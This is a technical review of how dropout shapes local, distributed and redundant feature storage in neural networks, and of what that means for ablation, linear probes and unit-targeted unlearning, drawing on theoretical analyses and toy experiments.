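# Distributed and localised representations in neural networks: effects on ablation, probing and unlearning

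## What it means for knowledge to sit in one unit or in many

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, the weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Nobody decides in advance where in the network a skill or fact should go. After training, that skill or fact may depend on one small component, on a great many that each contribute a little, or on several that would each be enough alone. Researchers who want to find or remove knowledge in a network need to know which, because many of their tools work on one component at a time. The answer may depend on the training method. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at every training step, penalises reliance on any single part, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how this affects where knowledge is stored.

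### Units, directions and features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each resulting number is the activation of one *unit*, or neuron. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same weights at every position in the picture. In these networks, a unit means one feature map, which is the whole grid of activations that one set of weights produces. Most language models are transformers. They alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers. Each layer adds its output to a shared running total called the residual stream.

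A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a bed" or "is Python code". This definition is loose, but the field doesn't have a much tighter one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably give its own unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

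The activations of a layer with 1,000 units are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of units. A single unit is the direction with weight one on that unit and zero on the rest. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks mostly represent features as directions. On this view, if two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, and the next layer can pick out either feature with one weighted sum.

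A feature's direction need not line up with a unit. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with units. The residual stream has no such step, so if all its directions were rotated and the weights that read from it undid the rotation, the network would compute exactly the same thing. It therefore makes little sense to ask which unit of the residual stream holds a feature.

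### Spread out is not the same as copied

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definitions. In a local representation, one computing element stands for one entity, while in a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements stands for each entity, and each element takes part in representing many entities. The second definition combines two properties (many units per feature and many features per unit), and it helps to begin with the first property alone.

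Suppose that a later part of the network adds up the signals for "contains a bed" and counts a bed as present if the sum reaches 0.5. In photographs without a bed, all the units concerned are at zero. Here are four ways to store the feature:

| | Storage | Sum with all units working | Sum after losing one unit | Losses needed before detection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | One unit carrying 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
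| (b) | Ten units carrying 0.1 each | 1.0 | 0.9 | 6 |
| (c) | Two full copies, each carrying 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| (d) | One unit carrying 1.0, and a backup that acts only when the first is silent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

Case (a) is a *local code*, in which one unit alone signals the feature. Case (b) is a *distributed code*, in which many units each carry part of the signal. Cases (c) and (d) are *redundant codes*, which contain more than one copy of the signal, and any one copy is enough to signal the feature.

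People often confuse (b) with (c), since both survive the loss of a unit. But in (c) either unit is enough by itself, while (b) needs five units to reach the threshold. Spreading a code across units protects it only if the full signal exceeds the threshold by at least as much as the lost units contributed. The ten units in (b) can lose five because the threshold is half the full signal. If the threshold were 1.0, losing any one of the ten would break detection, and the spread-out code would be more fragile than the single unit, with ten points of failure instead of one.

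In case (d), the backup has to sit in a later layer, where its input can depend on whether the first unit is active, and it needs its own route to the evidence that there is a bed. Despite these requirements, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports something like it in a language model trained without any form of dropout. When one attention layer was knocked out, a later one partly compensated.

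### How dropout works

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits the quirks of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. For each training example, dropout sets each unit in the chosen layers to zero independently with probability p, the *dropout rate*. The version now standard also multiplies the activations of the surviving units by 1/(1 − p). The error signal flows back only through the surviving units, so the weights of a dropped unit get no correction from that example. After training, every unit is used.

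The rescaling keeps the average signal where it was. A unit with activation x contributes 0 with probability p and x/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and these average to x. Without some such correction at p = 0.5, later layers would receive about twice as much input after training as during it. The 2012 paper made the correction at the other end: it left the survivors alone during training and halved all outgoing weights afterwards. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe both conventions and treat them as equivalent, given suitable learning rates and starting weights. (Their p is the probability of *keeping* a unit, so the 0.8 they recommend for input layers is a dropout rate of 0.2.)

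Dropout produced large early gains. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues cut this to about 130 by using 50% dropout and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels.

Stochastic depth and LayerDrop are methods related to dropout that skip whole blocks of layers. Each training example skips a block with probability p, and the residual stream carries its activations past that block. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Drop Dropout* that implementations of these methods also differ in how they rescale outputs, and some don't rescale them. In their tests, multiplying the surviving blocks' output by 1/(1 − p) let the same training settings work across most dropout rates.

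Most large language models are no longer pretrained with unit-level dropout. According to Elhoushi and colleagues, GPT-3 and OPT kept the dropout setting from the first transformers, PaLM used dropout only in fine-tuning, and reports on Llama-style models stopped mentioning it. A model that passes only once over an enormous dataset has little chance to overfit, so it has less need for dropout.

### Ablation

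To *ablate* a component is to replace its activation with something uninformative and see what the network loses. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, as dropout does at random during training. *Cross-Model Comparative Loss for Enhancing Neuronal Utility in Language Understanding* (2023) uses dropout as a convenient way to ablate units. A network trained with dropout has therefore often run with zeroed units, but zeroing may put a network trained without it into states that never occurred during training. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the unit's average over a dataset. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) fixed each unit of several language models at its mean over 25,088 tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and recorded how much the prediction error changed. Most units barely mattered, but a small group mattered a good deal for rare tokens. Resample ablation replaces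 the activation with the unit's value on some other input.

Zeroing units one at a time gives the right answer in case (a) and a misleading one in the other three. The sum falls to 0.9 in (b) and halves to 1.0 in (c), while in (d) the backup takes over. The bed detector still works in all three cases, so a researcher who looked only at detection would conclude that no unit matters. Removing units in groups would correct this, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of units, and the single-unit results don't show which group to remove.

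Case (d) also shows why researchers distinguish direct effects from total effects. The *direct effect* of a component is what it adds to the output while all other components stay fixed, which is 1.0 for the first unit. The *total effect* is the change in output after an ablation when later components can change in response, which is zero here. *Self-repair* is the part of the lost direct effect that those later changes make up for, in this case all of it.

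The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. Suppose one photograph in ten contains a bed. Mean ablation in (a) then fixes the unit at 0.1, and the network misses every bed. If six photographs in ten contained one, the mean would be 0.6, and the network would report a bed in every photograph. In (d), a value of 0.1 leaves the unit slightly active, so the backup may or may not act. Resampling can show that a single copy in (c) affects the output, which zeroing cannot. If one copy takes its value from a photograph with a bed while the network processes a photograph without one, the sum jumps from 0 to 1.0 and the network reports a bed that is not there.

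### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on a layer's recorded activations to predict whether a feature is present. It compares one weighted sum of the activations with a threshold and does not change the network. A *sparse probe* is limited to a few units.

A probe with access to the whole layer detects the bed in (a), (b) and (c), so its success does not distinguish them. Sparse probes can distinguish (b) from the other two once there is noise. Suppose every unit receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe on the single unit of (a), or on either copy in (c), is still almost always right. A probe on one unit of (b) is right about 69% of the time, and a probe on all ten about 94%. Accuracy that rises as the probe gains units is therefore a sign that the knowledge is spread across them. But a one-unit probe on the first copy in (c) does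 not reveal the second. In (d) the backup is inactive whenever the first unit works, so a probe cannot find it in the recorded activations. If the first unit is deleted, a probe trained before the deletion fails, but the network still detects beds.

A probe shows that information is available, but not that the network uses it or represents it as a feature in its own right. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives the example of a layer with one unit for each pairing of colour and shape, such as red circle, red square and green circle. A linear probe can easily detect "red" by adding up the red units, but Olah does not think such a network should count as having a "red" feature.

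### Unit-targeted unlearning

*Unit-targeted unlearning* tries to remove a skill or fact by deleting or editing the units that seem to carry it. It needs a *forget set*, on which performance should fall, and a *retain set*, on which it should hold up. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used it to strip coding ability from language models. In the main version of their method, each unit gets the score

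score = (mean absolute activation on the forget set) / (mean absolute activation on the retain set + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They set the highest-scoring 2% of units to zero, compute the scores again on the damaged model, and repeat.

Let the forget set be photographs with beds, the retain set photographs without beds, and ε be 0.01. The unit in (a) scores 100, and deleting it stops detection. Each of the ten units in (b) scores 10, well above the score of about 1 for a unit that is equally active on both sets, so the score finds these units even though single ablations miss them. Deleting the first five has no visible effect, but the sixth deletion lowers the sum to 0.4 and detection fails. Both copies in (c) score 100. In (d) the first unit scores 100 and the backup 0, so a single round of deletion removes the first unit and activates the backup.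 A second round of scoring would find the backup, and Pochinkov and Schoots give backups of this kind as one reason for pruning step by step.

A model that fails on the forget set may still hold some of the knowledge. In (b), after six deletions, the other four units still carry 0.1 each, and raising each to 0.125 makes the detector work again. Researchers can check for such remnants with a *relearning test*, in which they retrain the model briefly and measure how quickly the old performance returns. Pochinkov and Schoots did not run one because of the cost.

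### When units serve several features at once

So far each unit has responded to only one feature. Real units often respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call such units *polysemantic*. Let the unit in (a) also carry 1.0 for "contains a fireplace", and let half of the retain photographs show one. Ablating the unit now affects both features, and a probe that reads only this unit cannot tell beds from fireplaces. The unlearning score drops from 100 to about 2, so the unlearning method may not delete the unit. If it does, the network also loses the fireplace feature.

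How much deleting one feature damages others depends on how they share units. Suppose a feature is spread over ten units and fails when six are deleted. If all ten units also carry the same second feature, those six deletions destroy both. If each unit instead carries a different second feature, itself spread over ten units and able to tolerate the same number of deletions, the six deletions weaken six other features by 0.1 each and none of them fails. A spread-out feature can therefore be easier to remove cleanly than a localised one, provided that the features that share its units are spread out as well.

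Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) explain why sharing units across many values can represent a feature more accurately. Take a feature with k continuous parameters, such as an edge with a position and an orientation, and n units that each respond to a zone of radius r in the space of possible values. If the zones are small and separate, accuracy grows only as the k-th root of n. If they are large and overlap, it grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1), so for six parameters, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit alone is less precise. They add that few features can be present at once, because otherwise the overlapping patterns blur together.

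*Superposition* extends this sharing by storing more features than the network has units, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles and they interfere. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the five directions formed a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. In an idealised version with the 0.5 threshold, one active feature produces a reading of 1.0 for itself and 0.31 for each neighbour, so the neighbours are correctly counted as absent. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active, its reading is 0.62 and it is wrongly counted as present. The arrangement is useful only because this rarely happens.

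If the two dimensions are two units and the first feature lies along the first unit, zeroing the second unit leaves the first feature at full strength, weakens two others to 0.65 and wipes out the remaining two. Zeroing the first unit breaks three features. Neither deletion removes exactly one feature, although a probe for any of the five works well when few are active together.

Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a network of four units that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. Its units respond to mixtures of the two and look polysemantic when only one number is varied at a time, even though the network has more units than features. Olah also distinguishes two kinds of distributed representation. With four colours and four shapes, a network could use eight units, one per colour and one per shape, and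 represent a red circle by activating two of them. Or it could give each of the sixteen combinations its own pattern over four on/off units. Both codes spread an object over several units, but deleting a unit removes a particular colour or shape only in the first.

### Two opposed expectations about dropout

Under dropout, Hinton and colleagues wrote, a hidden unit "cannot rely on other hidden units being present". Both expectations grow out of that remark.

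One reading is that dropout encourages a network to store anything important in several places. In the storage example, at p = 0.5 and with the surviving units' outputs doubled, the signal gets through on half of the training steps in case (a), which relies on a single unit, and on 75% in cases (c) and (d). In case (b) it gets through on about 95%, because any three of the ten weak units are enough. Training should therefore favour spreading or copying. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, hypothesised that dropout leaves a language model with several independent copies of a fact. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) offers some theoretical support. It studies a small "student" network learning to imitate a "teacher", and shows that heavier dropout can hold the student in a phase where its units have not yet taken on different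 parts of the task. If this reading is right, unit-level methods will tend to miss knowledge stored in a dropout-trained network.

Dropout can also be read as forcing each unit to be useful by itself, because it has no reliable partners. Srivastava and colleagues rejected the idea that a network would simply make many copies of each unit, by analogy with a noisy line, where repeating a message is a poor way to protect it. They compared the aim of dropout to replacing one conspiracy of fifty people with ten conspiracies of five. As evidence, they showed the weights of two networks with 256 hidden units, trained to reconstruct handwritten digits with and without dropout. Single units appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout, but nothing meaningful in the other. Average activation was also lower with dropout, at about 0.7 compared with 2.0. The sparser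 activity was measured, but whether the units detected anything meaningful was judged by eye, on a very simple dataset.

Superposition provides another argument for this view, because reading a feature stored in superposition depends on several units staying in balance, and random deletions upset that balance. Pona (2023), in *Superposition and dropout*, found that dropout usually reduces superposition in toy models.

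Some researchers expected dropout to spread knowledge across many units, but their results suggest the opposite. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) proposed that dropout might make units draw on many others and so blur any grouping among them, but the networks trained with dropout split more cleanly into groups. Knowledge could still be spread across the units within each group. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make coding ability harder to remove from a language model, but found it easier to remove from the three model families trained with dropout than from the one trained without it. Those families also differ in training data and design, so dropout may not be the cause.

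Both expectations can hold in the same network. A network could have several units that are each highly specialised for beds, as in (c), so a sparse probe would find a clean bed unit, but deleting it would change nothing. The expectations conflict when we compare two networks that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout. If dropout spreads behaviour across units, deleting the best few units for a skill should hurt that skill less in the dropout-trained network than in the other. If dropout makes units more specialised, the same deletions should hurt the skill more in the dropout-trained network and leave its other skills more nearly intact.

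## Mathematical analyses of what dropout does to hidden units

Mathematical analysis can show exactly which arrangement of hidden units dropout favours in a simple enough network. In the simplest case, dropout favours spreading a signal evenly across the units, so that each one matters less. Some modest changes to the loss function, the number of features the network must represent or the network's width can reverse this result.

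### Why dropout favours units of equal weight

*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) analyses a linear network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit i has incoming weights vᵢ and outgoing weights uᵢ, so on an input x its activation is vᵢ·x and it adds uᵢ(vᵢ·x) to the output. The network learns a linear function by minimising squared error. The input components are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1.

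The random factor by which dropout multiplies each unit's contribution, 0 or 1/(1 − p), has an average of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). In this network the average output therefore stays the same, and the expected squared error is the ordinary error plus the variance that dropout adds. Because dropout acts on each unit independently, the variances from the different units simply add up. The average squared size of unit i's contribution is ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖², where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, so training with dropout minimises

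ordinary error + λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖², where λ = p/(1 − p).

Setting unit i to zero in the trained network changes the output by uᵢ(vᵢ·x). The mean square of that change is ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖², which is the unit's term in the added sum. In this network, dropout therefore penalises the sum of the mean squared changes from all single-unit ablations.

The weight of unit i here means ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖. Suppose a network with one input and one output has to compute y = x, and p = 0.5, so that λ = 1. With a single unit of weight 1, the penalty is 1. With two units of weights 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and with weights of 0.5 each it is 0.5. With ten equal units, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. All of these networks compute the same function, and n equal units have a penalty of λ/n.

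Mianjy and colleagues proved that for any network, even one with many inputs and outputs, there is another that computes the same function and whose hidden units all have equal weight. Every global optimum of training with dropout therefore gives all hidden units equal weight. When they trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences between the units' weights shrank towards zero, and did so faster at higher dropout rates. If a network's outgoing weights are the same as its incoming ones, the local optima also give all hidden units equal weight, however low the dropout rate.

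The theorem predicts that units will be equally important, but only sometimes that each will carry a mixture of features. If two units must represent two features, and each feature should affect the output with strength 1, then giving each unit one feature results in a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 at p = 0.5. The penalty is also 2 if both units carry an even mixture of the features, so it does not distinguish a local code from a distributed one. If the strengths are instead 1.5 and 0.5, one unit per feature has a penalty of 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, while an even mixture still has a penalty of 2, so the penalty favours the distributed code.

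### When spreading a feature pays

The more informal argument that a feature has to spread across units to survive dropout, which Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, credit to earlier work by Marshall and Kirchner, depends on what counts as surviving. If a feature is spread evenly over n units, all of them stay switched on with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as n grows. But the standard deviation of the signal, as a share of its full size, is √(p/((1 − p)n)), which also falls. At p = 0.1 the figures are:

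| | One unit | Ten equal units |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that dropout removes no part of the signal | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Chance that dropout removes all of it | 0.10 | one in ten billion |
| Typical disturbance, as a share of the signal | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Chance that the rescaled signal reaches a threshold of 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| Chance that it reaches a threshold of 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Dropout damages the ten-unit signal on about two steps in three, but usually only slightly. Squared error penalises one large mistake more than many small ones, so the spread-out code performs better in the linear network. As in the storage example, the single unit is safer if the next layer needs nearly the whole signal.

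For spreading to help, there must also be more hidden units than features. Suppose that k features of strength 1 share r hidden units, with k no larger than r. The lowest possible penalty in the linear network is λk²/r, or λk/r per feature. With ten units and p = 0.5, the penalty per feature is 0.1 for one feature, 0.5 for five and 1 for ten. Each feature would also have a penalty of 1 if it had a single unit of its own, so spreading ten features over ten units gains nothing. When one of those ten features is active, dropout disturbs its own output less than if the feature had its own unit, but it also disturbs the other nine outputs, and the total squared error is the same.

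When hidden units are scarce, the optimal network under dropout may leave out a feature entirely. Mianjy and colleagues showed that this network shrinks every feature and discards those that are too weak. For two features of strengths 1 and 0.1 at p = 0.5, their formula implies that a network with two hidden units keeps the strong feature at 0.67 and drops the weak one, whereas a network with twenty keeps them at 0.95 and 0.05.

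Bereska and colleagues found a similar effect in small nonlinear networks. They trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on three parity problems (deciding whether the number of ones among four bits is odd) at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. To estimate how many features each network used, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They then measured how evenly the total activation was divided among those directions. The estimate fell by up to half as the dropout rate rose, most sharply in the narrow networks. They suggest that copies of the important features left no room for the others. Accuracy also fell, so the networks may never have learned some of the missing features. Bereska and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory.

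### Dropout can stop units from specialising

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* gives precise conditions under which heavy dropout keeps a student network's hidden units from ever specialising. The student and teacher each have two layers. Training is online (each random input appears only once) and changes only the incoming weights of the student's hidden units.

Early in training, the student's error settles on a plateau where every student unit is an equal blend of all the teacher's units. Without dropout, this state is unstable. If a student unit becomes slightly more similar to one teacher unit than to the others, the difference grows until different student units match different teacher units. The paper's main result on specialisation is that, when the student has as many hidden units as the teacher and the learning rate is small, these slight differences die away above a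 critical dropout rate, which depends on the number of units. The student then stays on the plateau however long training continues. Numerical solutions of the training equations agree closely with the predicted threshold.

A likely reason is that losing a specialised unit does more damage than losing a blended one. If a student with two specialised units loses one, its output is missing half of the teacher's function, whereas a blended unit still covers a little of both halves. At a very small learning rate, however, the student's units on the plateau are all identical, so the hidden layer carries only one number, the response to the blend. The teacher's separate features are absent, so a linear probe could not recover them, and the plateau should not be read as storing those features safely in many places.

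A student that stays on the plateau can be more accurate than one that specialises. In one set of calculations, a student with two units learned from a teacher with one, using very noisy labels. A dropout rate of 0.3 kept the student unspecialised and gave a lower error than a rate of 0.04, which let it specialise. A researcher who picked the dropout rate by test error could therefore choose one above or below the threshold, depending on how noisy the data were. Below the threshold, the student's units specialise, though imperfectly, so moderate dropout is compatible with fairly local codes in this setting.

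### Condensation: many units, few directions

In a network with ReLUs or other nonlinear steps, dropout produces the same penalty as in the linear case if it acts only on the last hidden layer, because the network is linear from that layer to the output. *Implicit Regularization of Dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) derives this penalty for squared error and a single output. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the units' squared contributions to the output, averaged over the training examples. No later layer can change in response to an ablation, so each unit's contribution is both its direct and its total effect.

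Suppose two units must together produce an output of 1 on each of two training examples. If one unit handles the first example and the other handles the second, their contributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the squares add up to 2. If each unit contributes (0.5, 0.5), the squares add up to 1. Any part of one unit's contribution that the other must cancel raises the penalty without improving the output. The penalty is lowest when both units respond in the same pattern. For ReLU units that are active on both examples, this means their incoming weights point in the same direction.

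Zhang and Xu found that dropout makes the incoming weights of many units line up in a few shared directions, which they call *condensation*. They tested networks with 1,000 hidden units, initialised so that ordinary training barely moves the incoming weights. The weights stayed close to their starting values without dropout but gathered into a handful of directions with it. When a network was trained to match a teacher network with a single hidden unit, its units' incoming weights ended up in only two directions. The noise from training on two examples at a time did not have this effect, so randomness alone doesn't explain condensation.

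They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. In two of its layers, they counted how many directions were needed for every unit's incoming weights to lie within about 18 degrees of at least one direction. The count was lower with dropout. This is some evidence that condensation also occurs outside the networks covered by the proof, which are ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one input. Condensation doesn't always occur even in small networks, since training on a single example produces none.

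Condensed units all respond to the same feature, so a sparse probe can read that feature from any of them. Each unit supplies only part of the feature's signal to the output, however, and if a hundred contribute equally, ablating one removes just 1% of that signal. Condensation is therefore one way both expectations about dropout can hold in the same network.

Each additional copy lowers the penalty, so the penalty does not determine a particular number of copies, but the reductions shrink quickly. At λ = 1, going from one unit to ten lowers the penalty by 0.9, and going from ten to a hundred lowers it by only 0.09. Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, argue from experiments on image classifiers that a network needs no more copies than the dropout rate used in training requires.

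### Cases in which dropout creates dependence between units

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with particular others. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, proved that it can also cause co-adaptation. In their task, a ReLU network has to output 1 when all its inputs are 1, and 0 when they are all 0. Positive weights are enough for this. But if the network is wide enough and has more than 18 inputs, and dropout removes inputs and hidden units with probability 0.5, every optimal solution contains at least one negative weight.

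The negative weights cancel the noise that dropout creates. With positive weights alone, the activations in the first hidden layer rise and fall with the number of surviving inputs. The proof compares such networks with one built from many copies of a block of hidden units. The first unit in the block responds to input 1. The second responds to input 2 only if input 1 is missing, the third responds to input 3 only if inputs 1 and 2 are both missing, and so on. Exactly one unit in the block is therefore active whichever inputs dropout removes, unless it removes all of them. With 20 inputs, a very wide network of this kind has an expected error of about 0.0000005, while no network without negative weights can get below 0.0014.

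This block works like case (d) in the storage example, where a backup acts only when the first unit is silent. On an intact input, only the first unit of each block is active. Ablating input 1 silences that unit, and the second unit takes over, so the output does not change. Dropout can therefore reward self-repair directly. The block was constructed for a proof, and trained networks need not contain it. But Helmbold and Long also trained 1,000 pairs of small networks on a five-input version of the task, starting both networks in each pair from the same weights. The network trained with dropout tended to have more negative weights, with more in 584 pairs and fewer in 338.

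With some error measures, dropout can even favour concentrated weights. Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, studied dropout on the inputs of a classifier that makes a yes-or-no decision from their weighted sum. The classifier is trained with the logistic loss, which is closely related to the losses used for most image classifiers and language models. If one input has a large weight and the rest have none, removing that input leaves the classifier giving each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Dropout removes the input on a fraction p of the steps, so the penalty never exceeds 0.69p, however large the weight becomes. Under squared error, doubling the weight would quadruple the penalty.

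Large weights on several inputs can incur a much larger penalty, which grows without limit as the weights grow if the inputs sometimes pull the decision in opposite directions. Helmbold and Long constructed a case in which one input is right 90% of the time, while a majority vote among the others is always right, but only by one vote. With more than 125 inputs and p = 0.5, the best classifier under dropout relies too heavily on the 90% accurate input and gets at least 10% of cases wrong. Training with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, if mild enough, finds the majority vote that is always right. When inputs agree, however, dropout encourages the classifier to share the decision among them. The same analysis applies to the output of a deep network, with the units of its last hidden layer as the inputs, so whether dropout spreads a decision over those units may depend on how often they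 disagree.

### What changes in deep and wide networks

The derivation of the penalty assumes that dropout leaves the average output unchanged, but a ReLU after the dropped units breaks this assumption. Helmbold and Long's 2017 paper gives an example with inputs of 1 and −1 and two hidden ReLU units, in which every weight is 1. The inputs cancel, so the network outputs 0, but when dropout removes only the −1, the hidden units become active. If the correct output is 8, the squared error is 64 without dropout, and the expected error with dropout at p = 0.5 is 54. The penalty is −10, so the noise improves the fit. Unlike the penalty in the linear network, this penalty also depends on the correct output. Once dropout acts on several ReLU layers, there is no general guarantee that equal units are best.

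Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, worked out what dropout does as a two-layer network becomes extremely wide. The penalty keeps its influence only if dropout leaves just a handful of units active at each step and the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/width, which would make training impractically slow. At ordinary learning rates, dropout becomes equivalent to computing an update for the full network and then applying it to a random selection of units.

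This agrees with the calculation for the linear case. In Chizat and colleagues' set-up, each unit supplies about 1/width of the output from the start, so the signal is already spread out. With 4,000 equal units and p = 0.5, dropout disturbs the output by less than 2%, so spreading the signal further would gain little. When they trained a network of that width to distinguish two handwritten digits, thinning the updates alone worked almost as well as full dropout.

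If the same holds in practice, dropout may have little effect on where a wide network stores information. But the limit assumes that the task stays fixed as the number of units grows. A language model has many features to store, so it may have few units per feature even when the layer is wide. Zhang and Xu's experiments also used a learning rate of 0.001 with 1,000 units, a combination that may fall in the range where the penalty still matters, although the two papers scale their networks differently.

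Copies of a feature are more useful in deeper networks, because the signal has to get through every layer. If a feature depends on a single unit in each of ten layers, at p = 0.1 it reaches the output intact on only 35% of training steps. With two interchangeable units in each layer, it gets through on about 90%. In *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, Devlin and Sanders (2025) studied the extreme case, in which dropout leaves no path from input to output. They showed that this can make training break down in networks without biases (constants normally added to units' weighted sums), and argued less formally that networks with biases can suffer in the same way. A transformer's residual stream provides a route around each layer, which should make complete blockage less of a concern there.

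### What each analysis predicts for single-unit ablation

| Analysis | Setting | Expected result of ablating one hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mianjy and colleagues | Linear network, squared error | A small change, of the same average size for every unit |
| *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* | Student and teacher of equal size, small learning rate | Above the critical dropout rate, equal damage to all parts of the task; below it, damage mostly to one part |
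| Zhang and Xu | Dropout on the last hidden layer only | A small change, because other units with the same direction remain |
| Helmbold and Long, 2017 | Dropout on the inputs and all hidden ReLU layers | Possibly no change, if a backup in a later layer takes over |
| Helmbold and Long, 2015 | Final yes-or-no decision, logistic loss | A large change for one dominant unit, if the units often disagree |
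| Chizat and colleagues | Very wide two-layer network, ordinary learning rate | A very small change, with or without dropout |

Most of these analyses are consistent with single ablations having small effects, so finding small effects doesn't show which analysis describes a given network. Removing units in groups is more informative. If the units have condensed, deleting all those that share a direction should remove one feature and leave the rest largely intact. If the network is stuck on the unspecialised plateau, deleting any group of units will not have this effect, because the features never separated.

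## Experiments on toy and synthetic networks

When researchers train a network on artificial data, they know exactly which features the input contains, so they can check unit by unit how the network stores them. They can also test directly whether dropout produces specialised units. In small networks, the answer depends heavily on the dropout rate, and results from high rates do not hold at low ones.

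### Counting local codes

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort 500-bit strings into ten classes, with 50 strings per class. Each string was divided into ten blocks of 50 bits, one for each class. All the bits in the block for the string's own class were ones, as were a randomly placed third of the bits in the other blocks. The networks were trained to output a 50-bit pattern for each class rather than activate a single output unit.

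They counted a hidden unit as a local code if its activations for all the strings of one class lay entirely above, or entirely below, its activations for all the other strings, with a gap of more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained hundreds of networks at each dropout rate:

| Dropout rate | Networks | Mean number of local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
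| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0–125 |

Gale and colleagues summarise this as an increase with dropout, but the large increase appears only at dropout rates of 70% and 90%, which they say are rarely used because they slow training. Between 20% and 50%, which they give as the normal range, the mean differs from the no-dropout mean by only about an eighth, and at 20% it is lower. With this many networks, that fall is about six standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

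Their explanation is that duplicate local codes protect the network against dropout. At a dropout rate of 20%, they argue, a fully distributed code loses 20% of its information on every training step. A local code is untouched on 80% of steps and lost on the rest, and a second local code for the same class covers most of those losses. This explanation fits the results well at high dropout rates, where 74 local codes for ten classes is about seven per class, but poorly at 20%, where the number of local codes fell. Duplicates can't be the full explanation at 90% either, since dropout would remove all seven copies on nearly half of the steps, so the rest of the hidden layer presumably helped.

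The number of local codes also depends on the cutoff of 0.05. Gale and colleagues found more local codes after longer training, and thought this was most likely because nearly selective units had crossed the cutoff. Heavy dropout might raise the count in the same way, by widening gaps that already existed. Gale and colleagues also did not ablate any units, so they did not check whether the supposed duplicates can substitute for each other.

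There are reasons to doubt that ordinary classifiers behave like this. When Gale and colleagues gave the network one output unit per class, as most image classifiers have, local codes became very rare. Local codes also disappeared once about 40% of the 1s in each class's block had been randomly deleted, so they seem to need a feature that every member of the class shares. A follow-up, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), examined about 5,200 units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found none that came close to a local code. That test was much harsher, though, because a single image on the wrong side is enough to fail a unit, and the study used more than 700,000 images.

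### An autoencoder with too few units

In those networks there were far more hidden units than classes. Superposition arises in the opposite situation, and researchers usually study it in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The version that Elhage and colleagues introduced is

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

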